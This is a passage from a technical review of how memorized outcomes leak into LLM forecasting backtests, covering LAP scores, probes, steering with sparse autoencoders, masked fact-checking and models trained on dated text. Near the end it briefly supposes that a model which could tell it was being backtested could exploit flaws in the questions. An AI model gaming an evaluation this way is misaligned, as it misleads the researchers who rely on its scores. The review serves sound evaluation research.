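LAP = exp[(1/|*S*|) Σ log *P*(*wₜ* | *w*₁, …, *wₜ*₋₁)]

where the sum runs over the set *S* of those tokens. If a headline has ten tokens and the two least likely have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, its LAP is 0.02. A text that the model saw in training should contain fewer very improbable tokens and therefore score higher.

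Gao and colleagues use the score to estimate whether a headline was in a model's training data, which does not establish that the model can reproduce the outcome. They assume that training data containing a headline usually also contains reports of what happened next. The score is also imperfect because a formulaic headline can score high even if it was not in the training data. In earlier research on Wikipedia texts, the same score separated texts in the training data from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance.

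In slides from May 2026 with the same title, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ask about the outcome directly. One of their headlines, from July 28, 2020, reports that Kodak's shares had tripled after a government loan. A separate prompt leaves out the headline and asks whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on July 29. The model may answer only "up", "down" or "unknown", and the new measure is

LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

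For Kodak, the probability of "up" was about 0.9999. A later revision of the paper also uses this definition. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, has a stated training cutoff of December 2023.

The average LAP for share prices was between 0.31 and 0.61 in each year from 2012 to 2019. It reached 0.88 in 2020, then fell to 0.39, 0.18 and 0.016 over the next three years and to zero in 2024. Nearly all of this decline came before the training cutoff, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a collapse at the cutoff. The training data may have contained fewer reports about the later years, or the model may have learned to answer "unknown" about recent dates, in which case it could still know something about dates with a low LAP.

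A high LAP doesn't mean that the model is recalling the answer either, because a model that confidently predicts "up" every time has a LAP of 1. To check for recall, the researchers tested whether *P*(up) − *P*(down) predicted the actual return. In the half of the data with higher LAP, an increase in this difference from 0 to 1 was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. In the other half, they found no relationship.

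The model therefore recalls only a little. A confident "up" and a confident "down" differ by 2 on this scale, which corresponds to about 0.6 percentage points of return. Perfect recall of the direction would probably separate them by several points, since the returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. LAP seems to measure, in large part, how readily the model guesses.

### Are forecasts better where recall is stronger?

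Gao and colleagues use Sarkar and Vafa's split of an outcome into the best possible forecast, *μ*(*X*), and an unforeseeable remainder, *ε*. They assume that leakage adds some of *ε* to the model's forecast:

*μ̂* = *μ*(*X*) + *γLε*

Here *L* is how strongly the model has memorized this particular outcome, and *γ* is how much its memory affects its forecasts. Both lie between 0 and 1, and LAP is a proxy for *L*. The equation separates memorization from use, since a model with a high *L* and a *γ* of zero has memorized the outcome but forecasts without using it.

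Nobody can observe *γ*, so the researchers look for its effect with a regression:

*Y* = *β*₁*μ̂* + *β*₂LAP + *β*₃(LAP × *μ̂*) + error

If *γ* is zero, *β*₃ should be zero. A positive *β*₃ means the forecasts track the outcomes more closely where recall is stronger, which the researchers take as a sign of leakage.

They ran this regression on two forecasting tasks from earlier research. In one, Llama reads a Bloomberg headline and rates it good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price, and *Y* is the next day's return in percentage points. In the other, it reads the first 1,000 words of an earnings call and predicts the company's capital spending on a five-step scale from −1 to +1. *Y* is the actual spending two quarters later, as a percentage of total assets. In the table, *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are conventionally significant.

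| | Returns from headlines | Capital spending from earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Data from before the cutoff | 91,357 headlines, 2012–2023 | 106,994 company-quarters, 2006–2020 |
| Effect of raising the forecast by 1, ignoring LAP | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| The same effect where LAP is 0 | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Extra effect where LAP is 1 (*β*₃) | 0.162 (*t* = 3.64) | 0.512 (*t* = 2.01) |
| Effect after the cutoff, ignoring LAP | 0.436 | 0.230 |

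Returns were 0.14 points higher for good headlines than for neutral ones when the model's output indicated no memory of the day, and 0.30 points higher when it indicated certainty of remembering. Raising LAP by one standard deviation increased the forecast's effect by about 32% for returns and 12% for capital spending, compared with 37% and 19% under the original definition.

The spending result is weaker and rests on few cases. LAP was above 0.5 for only 2.1% of company-quarters, because the model usually answered "unknown".

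Gao and colleagues also checked that LAP isn't simply another measure of confidence. When they added the probability the model gave to its chosen headline rating, *β*₃ barely changed.

A positive *β*₃ could still arise without leakage. LAP was highest in 2020, when share prices swung widely. If good news is followed by larger price rises in a turbulent year, the same forecast will be associated with a larger return, even if the forecaster has no memory of that year. The regression removes the average return on each date, but this doesn't correct for news having larger effects on some dates than on others.

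The researchers' main answer to such objections is that *β*₃ was no longer significant after the training cutoff (*t* = 1.06 for returns and 1.35 for spending). However, LAP was almost exactly zero for every observation in that period, and without variation in LAP, the regression could not have found an interaction, whatever its cause. The forecasts' effect on returns also more than doubled after the cutoff, which is hard to explain if memory accounted for much of the effect.

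The 2025 version had a better check, because familiarity scores still vary among headlines that the model never saw. For Llama-2 between September 2023 and December 2024, *β*₃ was not significant, and in a resampling test, the chance of getting the earlier, higher estimate from such data was 3.3%. Another check would combine Llama-3.3's LAP values with forecasts from a model whose training ended before the events. If *β*₃ were still positive, memory could not be the reason.

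The test can also miss leakage when memory is very good. Let *V* be the variance of the predictable part, *σ*² the variance of *ε*, and *s* = *γL*. The equation for the contaminated forecast implies that outcomes rise with forecasts at a rate of

(*V* + *sσ*²) / (*V* + *s*²*σ*²)

If *σ*² is four times *V*, the rate is 1 without leakage and 1.62 at *s* = 0.3. It returns to 1 at *s* = 1 because the forecast then equals the outcome and needs no scaling. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the rate never falls as LAP rises. The problem is smaller for coarse ratings such as good, neutral and bad, which have a fixed range.

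None of the forecasting prompts sets a date limit, so the results don't show that models ignore such a limit. The researchers nevertheless write that prompt instructions and masking are ineffective because they leave the term *γLε* in place. The equation doesn't imply this, since an instruction might reduce *γ*. Running the regression on prompts with and without a date limit would show whether it does.

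### Probes for outdated knowledge

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labeled examples, leaving the language model unchanged, and then test the probe on new examples. If a classifier this simple can predict the label, the activations contain information related to it.

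Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used probes to detect outdated knowledge. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company in a given year. A question counted as outdated for a model if whoever held the role that year had taken it up only after the model's training cutoff. For example, when asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.

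A probe could score well on this task by using only the year in the question. A model's knowledge of who holds a post can be outdated only for years after its cutoff, so it is never outdated for a question about 2014 but often is for one about 2026. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested their probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. They also made sure that no fact appeared in both training and testing. The table shows each model's AUROC before and after they restricted the years.

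| Model | Training cutoff | All years | Years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 |

Existing methods, such as measuring how uncertain the model is about its answer, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. A model can repeat an outdated name as confidently as a current one.

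The restriction weakens the clue from the year but does not eliminate it, although the researchers say it does. For a model trained to 2022, a question about 2026 is still more likely to be outdated than one about 2024, because there has been more time for a change. The scores are highest for Llama-2, which has the widest range of later years, and lowest for the three models with the narrowest ranges. A remaining clue could explain this pattern, but those three models also had fewer outdated examples to learn from.

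Activations could reveal a change that happened after training ended, because the weights can contain clues that a change was likely, such as how long coaches usually stay at a club. The weights can't contain the news itself, so a probe that detects such clues is detecting a reasonable expectation, which a date limit would allow a model to use.

To rule out clues in the question, Elbadry and colleagues compared pairs of models on identical prompts about posts whose holders changed between the models' training cutoffs. The probe for the earlier model gave the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. They conclude that the probes detect each model's own knowledge. But each model's probe was trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Two classifiers that saw only the words of the prompt could also disagree, because a change in 2023 makes a question outdated for a model trained to 2022 but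 not for one trained to 2024. Training such classifiers would be a useful control.

### Fact-checking with hidden names

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026), a model judging a claim must not use information that became known only after someone made the claim. The paper gives the example of the claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In 2020 Facebook removed posts repeating it, and in May 2021 it allowed them again. A model that judges the claim today might rely on how the debate later developed.

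One of their tests, which they call a probe, reads token probabilities instead of activations. They gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 claims from a fact-checking benchmark and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. They then replaced the names in each claim with placeholders and repeated the comparison. The table shows how many claims Qwen3-14B and two comparison models judged correctly.

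| Model | True claims, original → masked | False claims, original → masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.1% → 13.1% | 84.6% → 93.7% |
| phi-4 (14 billion weights) | 27.7% → 3.9% | rose |
| GPT-2-XL (control) | 39.4% → 68.6% | not stated |

Qwen rejected more of both the true and the false claims. Because 68% of the claims were false, its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

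GPT-2-XL is the control because its training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It can't have memorized the outcomes of those claims, so masking should affect it only by removing ordinary information. Masking made GPT-2-XL accept more claims and Qwen accept fewer. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop comes from memorized outcomes.

Masking might simply push each model toward its default answer, in which case it should affect true and false claims alike. For Qwen, the probability of "True" fell by 0.279 on true claims and 0.089 on false ones. For GPT-2-XL, it rose by nearly the same amount on both.

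This shows that the names helped Qwen tell true claims from false ones, but GPT-2-XL is too weak a control to show why. Its accuracy on the original claims was 60.6%, lower than it would have scored by calling every claim false. As Zhang and Stadie warned about weak controls, a model that can't use legitimate information can't show how much is lost when that information is removed. In one example, "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. A capable model might reject that claim even if it remembered nothing about 2020.

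Some of what Qwen remembered may also have been permitted. Another example is the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020. He had announced his candidacy that July, so a fact-checker could have confirmed the claim at the time. The prompt also told the model to answer from its own knowledge and set no date limit.

### Information that a classifier leaves unused

Lu and Setiawan also measured outcome information in the activations. For each claim, they averaged the values in Qwen's last layer and compressed them into a shorter list, *R*, from which a small classifier judged the claim. Another model wrote a short statement of how events had turned out, and the researchers turned it into a list of numbers, *K*. They did the same with the evidence available when the claim appeared, *E*. Leakage was then

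*R*²(*K* from *R* and *E*) − *R*²(*K* from *E* alone)

where *R*² is the share of the variation in *K* that a regression explains for claims it was not fitted on.

With eight numbers in *R*, the leakage was 0.168, and the classifier's macro-F1 (a score that weighs true and false claims equally) was 0.607. With two numbers, leakage fell to 0.046, but macro-F1 fell only to 0.577. Most of the measured information about outcomes must therefore have been in parts of *R* that the classifier hardly used.

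This is a clear case of a regression decoding information that a classifier doesn't rely on. But Lu and Setiawan trained the classifier themselves, so the result doesn't show which information Qwen uses when it answers a question.

The measure also overestimates how much the activations contain about outcomes. A claim about a vaccine usually leads to an outcome statement about the same vaccine, so *R* can help predict *K* from the topic alone. The evidence *E* only partly corrects for this, because the numbers representing it keep just 24% of the variation in the original representation. About 41% of the outcome statements also contained negations or words that hint at the verdict. Repeating the measurement with a model trained before the events would show how much of the apparent leakage comes from the topic.

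Lu and Setiawan found a similar gap between available and used information when they varied the evidence. With evidence from before each claim, Qwen judged 78.2% of claims correctly. Adding later evidence raised this to 84.4%, partly because more than half the claims had no datable earlier evidence. For claims that did, the gain was 3.1 points. The small classifier showed almost no gain, which Lu and Setiawan attribute to the classifier barely using the evidence.

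### Changing the activations

Even an accurate probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe reads. Activations contain many by-products of processing a text, and some of them never affect the next token. To test whether the model uses a piece of information, an evaluator has to change it and see whether the answer changes. Fake dates and edited passages change it in the prompt. Interventions on activations change it inside the model, so they could in principle target one piece of information without altering the prompt.

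*Activation patching* uses two prompts that lead to different answers. Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the second prompt, replace the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones, and measure how far the answer moves toward the first:

recovery = (*d*(patched) − *d*(second)) / (*d*(first) − *d*(second))

Here *d* is the model's preference for the first answer over the second, measured in logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the first answer's advantage, and 0 means it had no effect.

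Elbadry and colleagues patched activations between prompts that differed only in the year, such as 2016 and 2024. In the first half of the network, replacing the activations at the year restored nearly the whole advantage. In late layers, the same replacement restored less than 5% of it, because the information had moved to other tokens by then. The experiment shows that the models use the year in the question and roughly where, but it doesn't test whether they use knowledge that a prompt forbids.

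The researchers also tested whether the models use the signal of outdated knowledge. They averaged the activations separately for outdated answers and for correct, current ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Removing this direction from the activations while the model was answering changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2 and between 4% and 9% of answers from three other models. Adding the direction had a larger effect, reducing the logit of the outdated name in all five models tested.

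*Steering* means pushing activations along a chosen direction. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the signal is present but usually too weak to affect the answer. Their evidence is indirect, because the direction they removed was a difference of averages, not the one the probe had learned. The model might also store the same information in other directions or recompute it in later layers.

The effect of adding the direction is even weaker evidence about normal use. The researchers made the added vector as long as an average activation vector, so they pushed the model into a state it might never reach by itself. The result shows that the direction can influence answers, but not that it usually does.

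### Steering forecasts with sparse autoencoders

To steer a forecast, researchers need a direction that corresponds to time or hindsight. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for such directions with *sparse autoencoders*. These are small networks that translate a model's activations *x* into a much longer list of features *z* and back again:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),  *x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

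ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *x̂* is the reconstructed activation. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses only a few active features at a time. After training, many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as dates. Researchers steer the model by *clamping* a feature, which means they fix it at a chosen value, translate the list back into activations and let the model continue from there.

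Merchant and Levy used questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, to find candidate features. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B the date each market had opened and asked every question four times. If a model chose the market's favorite at that time in all four answers, they counted the answer as aware of the date. If it chose the eventual outcome all four times and that outcome had not been the favorite, they counted the answer as lookahead bias. They then looked for features that were active more often in one group than in the other.

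This sorting assumes that a model using only permitted information can't beat the market. If such a model picked an outsider on good evidence and the outsider won, its answer would still count as lookahead bias.

The researchers kept five features for Gemma after discarding some that seemed to reflect quirks of the questions. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public database of features.

| Associated with | Layer and feature | Label |
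|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the date | 40, 24283 | by and before |
| Awareness of the date | 53, 9448 | years and dates |
| Lookahead bias | 31, 2450 | dates and years |
| Lookahead bias | 53, 9987 | years and subsequent events |
| Lookahead bias | 53, 861 | calendar year durations |

Only the first of these was useful for steering. The others differed between the two groups of answers, but changing them did not have the intended effect. A feature can therefore be a good indicator of lookahead bias without giving researchers a way to reduce it.

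### What steering changed

Steering had no reliable effect on the answers to the Kalshi questions. Merchant and Levy suspect that the models lack information about what people expected at the time, and so have nothing to replace the remembered outcome with. This seriously limits the use of steering in backtests, which often require a probability or a choice between a few outcomes.

Steering worked better on open-ended questions under an explicit date limit. In one task, the models named the three companies that a given firm would most want to buy over the next two years, forecasting from a date about a year before the firm announced a large acquisition. The researchers counted how often the real target appeared and subtracted an estimate of how often a model could have guessed it. In the other task, the models predicted what would drive a drug company's growth, and any drug or joint venture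 that became known only later counted as lookahead bias.

Amplifying the date-awareness features substantially reduced lookahead bias in both tasks, but suppressing the features associated with lookahead bias did not. In two published examples, which appear to come from Qwen, the model named Inmarsat as a target for Viasat in five of eight answers before steering and two of eight afterwards. For Microsoft and Activision Blizzard, the number fell from seven to three.

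The Microsoft example also shows that a lower count doesn't prove the model followed the limit. The forecast date was January 1, 2021, and Microsoft announced its purchase of Activision a year later. In the steered run, the model's reasoning mentioned the purchase, stated that nobody could have known about it yet, and recommended Discord, Atlassian and Unity instead. It also mentioned Microsoft's failed 2021 bid for Discord, and treated Discord as a permissible prediction. But the reasoning included earlier speculation about Activision too, so a forecaster who followed the limit might well have named it. If the model left Activision out because of the later deal, forbidden information still determined the answer.

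Steering one of Qwen's features reduced the measured bias but seemed to confuse the model about which period the question concerned, although its answers remained coherent. The model named fewer real targets partly because it was no longer answering from the right date. Merchant and Levy classify such features as "time-confused" and distinguish them from those that improve awareness of the date.

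The paper reports no gain in forecasting accuracy on events after the training cutoff, although its subtitle is *Improved Generalization Through Feature Steering*. The researchers checked general ability with two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and kept only settings that preserved at least 90% of the original scores. Steering might make a model's backtest scores more realistic without improving its forecasts. That would be useful, but only a comparison with later forecasts could show whether it had happened.

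Some damage also didn't show up in the exam scores. When the researchers clamped one feature at a high value, Chinese characters appeared inside English words, and at the highest values some answers collapsed into repetition. To attribute a change to awareness of the date, researchers would want to show that amplifying unrelated features equally strongly doesn't also reduce lookahead bias.

### From intervention to a test of the limit

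An intervention can mislead whether or not it changes the model's answer. If removing a direction from the activations has no effect, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If adding or removing the direction does change the answer, the intervention may have altered something besides the intended information, or damaged the model's ability to answer. Patching lowers this second risk because the inserted activations come from a real run of the model, but mixing activations from two prompts may still create a combination that no single prompt would produce.

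Researchers could use Eliseev and Seleznev's paired prompts for a more direct test. They could run the 2005 interest-rate question and its 2030 version, copy activations from the 2030 run into the 2005 run, and see which ones change the forecast. Patching only the date would mostly repeat the original experiment. Researchers would also need to find the activations that carry the remembered interest rate, which is harder, and replace only those, leaving the date and the three supplied figures unchanged. If the forecast then changed with the date limit still in the prompt, it would show that the model had been using the remembered rate despite being told to ignore it.

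This would require a model whose activations researchers can read and change, which in practice means open weights or the developer's cooperation. Probes and steering have the same requirement. Sparse autoencoders must also be available for the model, and the published set that Merchant and Levy used for Gemma covers only four layers. The models in these activation studies have between 2 and 27 billion weights, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models.

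Tests based on output probabilities need less access to the model than tests based on internal activations. The newer version of LAP and the masked fact-checking test use only the probabilities of the answer's first token, which Gao and colleagues note OpenAI's interface can return. The original LAP needs probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, which that interface doesn't provide. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its answer also depends on the reasoning it has just written, so a recall question would measure the outcome of that reasoning as well as what the model remembers.

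## What in-sample accuracy can and cannot support

Economists had a way to test forecasting models on the past long before language models existed, and it doesn't depend on anyone following an instruction. To find out how an inflation model would have done in May 2005, an economist fits its coefficients to data up to that month and records the forecast. The economist then adds the next quarter's data, fits the coefficients again and makes the next forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev describe this as the usual test for macroeconomic models. If *xₜ* is the data available at date *t* and *θₜ* stands for the coefficients fitted to data up to *t*, each forecast is

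*f*(*xₜ*; *θₜ*)

No figure from 2006 can affect the forecast made in May 2005, because none has entered the calculation. But the economist has to use the unrevised figures available at the time, and whoever chose the equation may already have known which equations later worked well.

A language model has a single set of weights, *θ_T*, fitted to text up to a much later date *T*. It uses them for every forecast:

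*f*(*xₜ*, date limit; *θ_T*)

Refitting would mean training a new model for every date. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatMacro* that even if the prompt stops a model from recalling later figures, later events still influence it because they shaped its weights. For example, a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may have learned to treat falling house prices as a warning, and it could apply that lesson to 2006 without recalling any facts about 2008.

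### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a model's average error on a sample is a valid estimate of its error on a wider population. In their setting, a researcher asks a model to predict an outcome *Yᵣ* from a text *r*, such as a share's return from a headline. A loss *ℓ*, such as the squared error, scores the model's answer *m*(*r*). The sample average is valid if and only if

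E[Σ *Dᵣ* × (*qᵣ*(*t* | sampled) / *qᵣ*(*t*) − 1) × *ℓ*(*Yᵣ*, *m*(*r*))] = 0

Here *Dᵣ* is 1 if the researcher's sample includes text *r* and 0 otherwise. The researcher usually doesn't know whether *r* was in the training data, so *qᵣ*(*t*) is the probability of its actual status, in or out. *qᵣ*(*t* | sampled) is the same probability given that the researcher sampled *r*. If whether a text is sampled is independent of whether the developer trained on it, the two probabilities are equal and the condition holds. If sampled texts are more likely than others to be in the training data, and the model does better on texts it was trained on, the measured error is too low.

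Ludwig and colleagues describe several designs that meet the condition. A researcher can use texts published after the developer released the model's weights, confidential documents that were never on the web, or a random sample from a known collection. In their example of random sampling, a researcher predicts citation counts for test papers drawn at random from economics papers from 2000 to 2020.

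This last design meets the condition even if the model has memorized every paper, because memorized papers are then as common in the sample as in the whole collection. The result correctly describes the model's accuracy on papers from those twenty years, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the model will be on papers not yet written. A backtest is usually meant to show how well a model will forecast in the future, and no method of sampling past questions makes them representative of future ones.

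The formula also depends only on whether the text *r* was in the training data. A backtest prompt is often newly written, but thousands of other documents report the outcome. The condition therefore has to cover those reports as well as the prompt. The same applies to confidential documents if newspapers reported what happened next.

To test whether economic datasets leak into training data, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. The model correctly predicted the House outcome for 91.2% of the bills and the Senate outcome for 92.5%. They attribute this accuracy to training data, but only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate, at 92.6% and 94.0%.

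A second test is better evidence that the bills were in the training data. Given the first half of each bill's description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. When instructed to consider nothing from after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that date limits don't remove leakage. However, a bill's description already exists on the day of its introduction, so reproducing it doesn't break that limit.

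### How leakage can reverse a ranking

Leakage matters less for deciding which of two models is better if both benefit from it equally. The table uses invented Brier scores to show what can happen if they don't.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest score | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Saved by leakage | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Measured score | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Lower is better, so A is the better forecaster by 0.02, but B appears better by 0.04. The ranking reverses whenever the difference in leakage (here 0.06) exceeds the difference in skill (here 0.02).

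A small amount of leakage is enough to produce the scores in the table. If leakage pulls every forecast the same fraction of the way to the outcome, as in Zhang and Stadie's formula, that fraction would be about 6% for A and 23% for B.

Leakage is also unlikely to be equal across models. A model with a later training cutoff could have learned more of the outcomes, and larger models tend to memorize more. In-sample rankings may therefore favor newer and larger models and exaggerate how fast forecasting ability is improving. Human forecasts made before the outcomes were known have no leakage, so a model compared with them keeps its whole gain from leakage as an advantage.

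### Studies that relied on a date limit

Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, asked Google's PaLM to forecast US inflation as of quarterly dates between 2019 and 2023. They told it to assume a past date and to use only information available then. They compared its forecasts for the current quarter and the next four with those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

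The table shows mean squared error, where lower is better. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At the default of 0.7, the researchers collected 509 answers for each date and horizon and averaged them. At zero, PaLM gave its single most likely answer.

| Forecasts made in | Number scored | Survey | PaLM, default | PaLM, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
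| 2020 | 20 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 4.83 |
| 2021 | 20 | 14.97 | 7.21 | 15.77 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| All | 75 | 5.70 | 3.02 | 5.80 |

About three quarters of PaLM's overall advantage comes from forecasts made in 2021, when inflation rose far above what the professionals expected. Leakage would produce this pattern, since it helps most with surprising outcomes. But a forecaster who understood the economy better would also have gained most that year. The advantage disappears at temperature zero. A few extreme answers don't explain this difference, because the median of the 509 answers did as well as their average.

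Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici acknowledge that these are in-sample forecasts, but they offer three reasons to think that PaLM followed the limit:

- Told to pretend that it was January 1, 2020, PaLM answered that Queen Elizabeth II was alive. She died in 2022.
- Its forecasts from February 2020 showed no sign of the pandemic's effect on inflation, while those from May 2020 did.
- When asked directly for past inflation, it gave figures close to the real ones, but its forecasts for the same quarters were quite different.

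These observations make it unlikely that PaLM simply copied remembered figures into its forecasts. They don't rule out a smaller influence, because a forecast that leakage has moved halfway to the truth can still be far from the actual figure. The question about the Queen is the weakest evidence because, as Alam and colleagues note, a model may recognize and exclude a famous event much more easily than an ordinary economic statistic.

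One quarter in the study also suggests the opposite. PaLM gave a poor answer when asked directly for inflation in the first quarter of 2023, probably because its training data did not yet include the figure. Its forecast for that quarter, made in February 2023, missed by about 1.7 percentage points, a squared error of 3.00. On the other sixteen dates, its average error in forecasting the current quarter was about 0.23. A single quarter proves little, but it is the only one in the study whose outcome PaLM apparently hadn't learned.

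In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) collected the education, employers and other public details of the survey's participants, and asked models to answer as each of these people would. The prompts also contained the economic data available at the time and the median forecast from the previous survey. The simulated forecasts of output and unemployment were more accurate than the human ones in 63–81% of the surveys.

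Their first defence is to restrict the models to information available at the time, and their second is that the models struggle to recall historical data. The second is weak because a model can fail to recall figures it has memorised, and GPT-4o recalled monthly unemployment figures almost exactly in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' test.

A better argument against simple recall is that the models depended heavily on the previous survey. When Hansen and colleagues left its median out of the prompt, the average error for output rose by between 53% and 757%. A model that just recalled the outcomes wouldn't have needed the median. But a model could start from the median and move slightly toward a remembered outcome. If it moved even 5% of the way every time, it would beat the median in every survey, so the share of surveys in which a model beats the median is especially sensitive to weak leakage.

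Hansen and colleagues also evaluated forecasts for 2024, after the training cutoff. This is the right kind of check, but a year contains only four surveys, too few to confirm an advantage measured over more than two decades.

In-sample tests don't always favor the model. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a model did not consistently beat human experts at forecasting European inflation, growth and unemployment. Its long-term inflation forecasts were almost never better than theirs. One exception was inflation from late 2012 to early 2015, when it fell further than many forecasters had expected.

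### The same prompt on unknown outcomes

Alam and colleagues tested whether such results hold up by using nearly the same prompt as Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici to predict inflation figures that did not exist yet. They queried GPT-4 Turbo every hour from May 13, 2024, to June 30, 2025. For comparison, they later gave the same model past dates from January 2019 to April 2024, with the usual date limit.

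Alam and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's estimates of the current month's inflation, which the statistical agency had not yet published, with those of a model at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate both on past dates and in live use, but the gap was much smaller on past dates. Its live forecasts for later months varied more from one answer to the next and responded little to changes in inflation. They conclude that the retrospective test "drastically overstates" how well GPT-4 Turbo forecasts.

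Leakage is only one possible reason for the drop in accuracy. Accuracy worsened from about April 2023, which was one of two training cutoffs OpenAI has given for the model and a year before the live forecasts began. Memorized figures would stop helping at that point, but the model's general knowledge of the economy would also start to go out of date. The live prompt included no recent data except the figure in an example of the answer format, "Jan2024: 3.2%". A professional who had read no news for a year would also have struggled. The experiment therefore shows that the in-sample result did not carry over to the same prompt in live use, but not how much of the loss came from leakage.

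It also used a different model from the earlier inflation study, so it doesn't directly test PaLM's advantage. Nor does it test Hansen and colleagues' approach, which supplies current data.

### Recording forecasts before the outcome

A forecast recorded before an event cannot be based on knowledge of the outcome, whatever the prompt says. Paleka and colleagues call recording forecasts in advance the gold standard. It also works for commercial models whose developers disclose little about their training. Ludwig and colleagues warn that developers may keep updating such models, and may even train them on the test questions that researchers send, but neither matters if the researcher stored the forecast before the event.

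ForecastBench, the benchmark that Zhang and Stadie used, stores models' forecasts before the questions resolve, so the forecasts cannot draw on the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie's data included questions that resolved as late as July 2026. But if a researcher gives a new model ForecastBench questions that have already resolved, that test is another backtest unless every outcome became known after the model's training ended.

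The disadvantage is the number of questions a researcher needs. Suppose two models have honest Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.20, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441

independent questions. A benchmark that draws on many subjects can collect these in a reasonable time. With one question per quarter about a single economic indicator, it would take 110 years.

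Questions are often not independent either. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, in 2023, picks a winner of the next US presidential election and makes every other political forecast fit that guess. This strategy does very well about half the time and very badly otherwise. A model could top a ranking this way even with hundreds of resolved questions, because one election would determine many of the answers.

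A live test also doesn't show that a model forecasts independently. Many questions stay open for months or years while people discuss them online, and the model may repeat a market price that it saw in training or found by searching. Repeating a price doesn't violate a limit on future information, but it weakens the claim that the model matches human forecasters by its own reasoning.

Unlike live tests, backtests are also limited to questions that someone can already score, and this limit can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2025 using a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a question already settled by 2025 could only have the answer "no". They found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. A model that could tell it was being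 backtested could exploit this flaw without remembering any outcome.

### Models trained only on earlier text

Researchers can also recreate the economists' method by training a separate model for each date. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The team selected pages by the date a web crawler saved them, so the text could not include later edits.

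A model also needs examples of how to respond to instructions, and people or modern models usually write these with knowledge of later events. Yan and colleagues instead had a current model turn each year's web pages into questions and answers, using only words from the page and a list of connecting words. This keeps later facts out of the answers, but later knowledge can still influence the examples less directly, because present-day models chose the pages and the questions.

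The models rated 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price, as a way to measure lookahead bias. In the clean setup, the model trained on data up to the end of each year rated the next year's headlines. In the contaminated setup, the 2024 model rated all of them. The table shows how many basis points the next day's return rose when the rating rose by one standard deviation.

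| Model series | Clean | Contaminated | Reported premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.4 |
| PIT-4B, a similar series with 4 billion weights | 29.6 | 32.7 | 40.1 |

Yan and colleagues highlight the premium of 26.4 basis points, which readers could mistake for the amount by which leakage inflated the result. The measured effect rose by only 4.7 points, or about 17%. The premium comes from a separate regression, which leaves aside fixed effects for companies and dates here:

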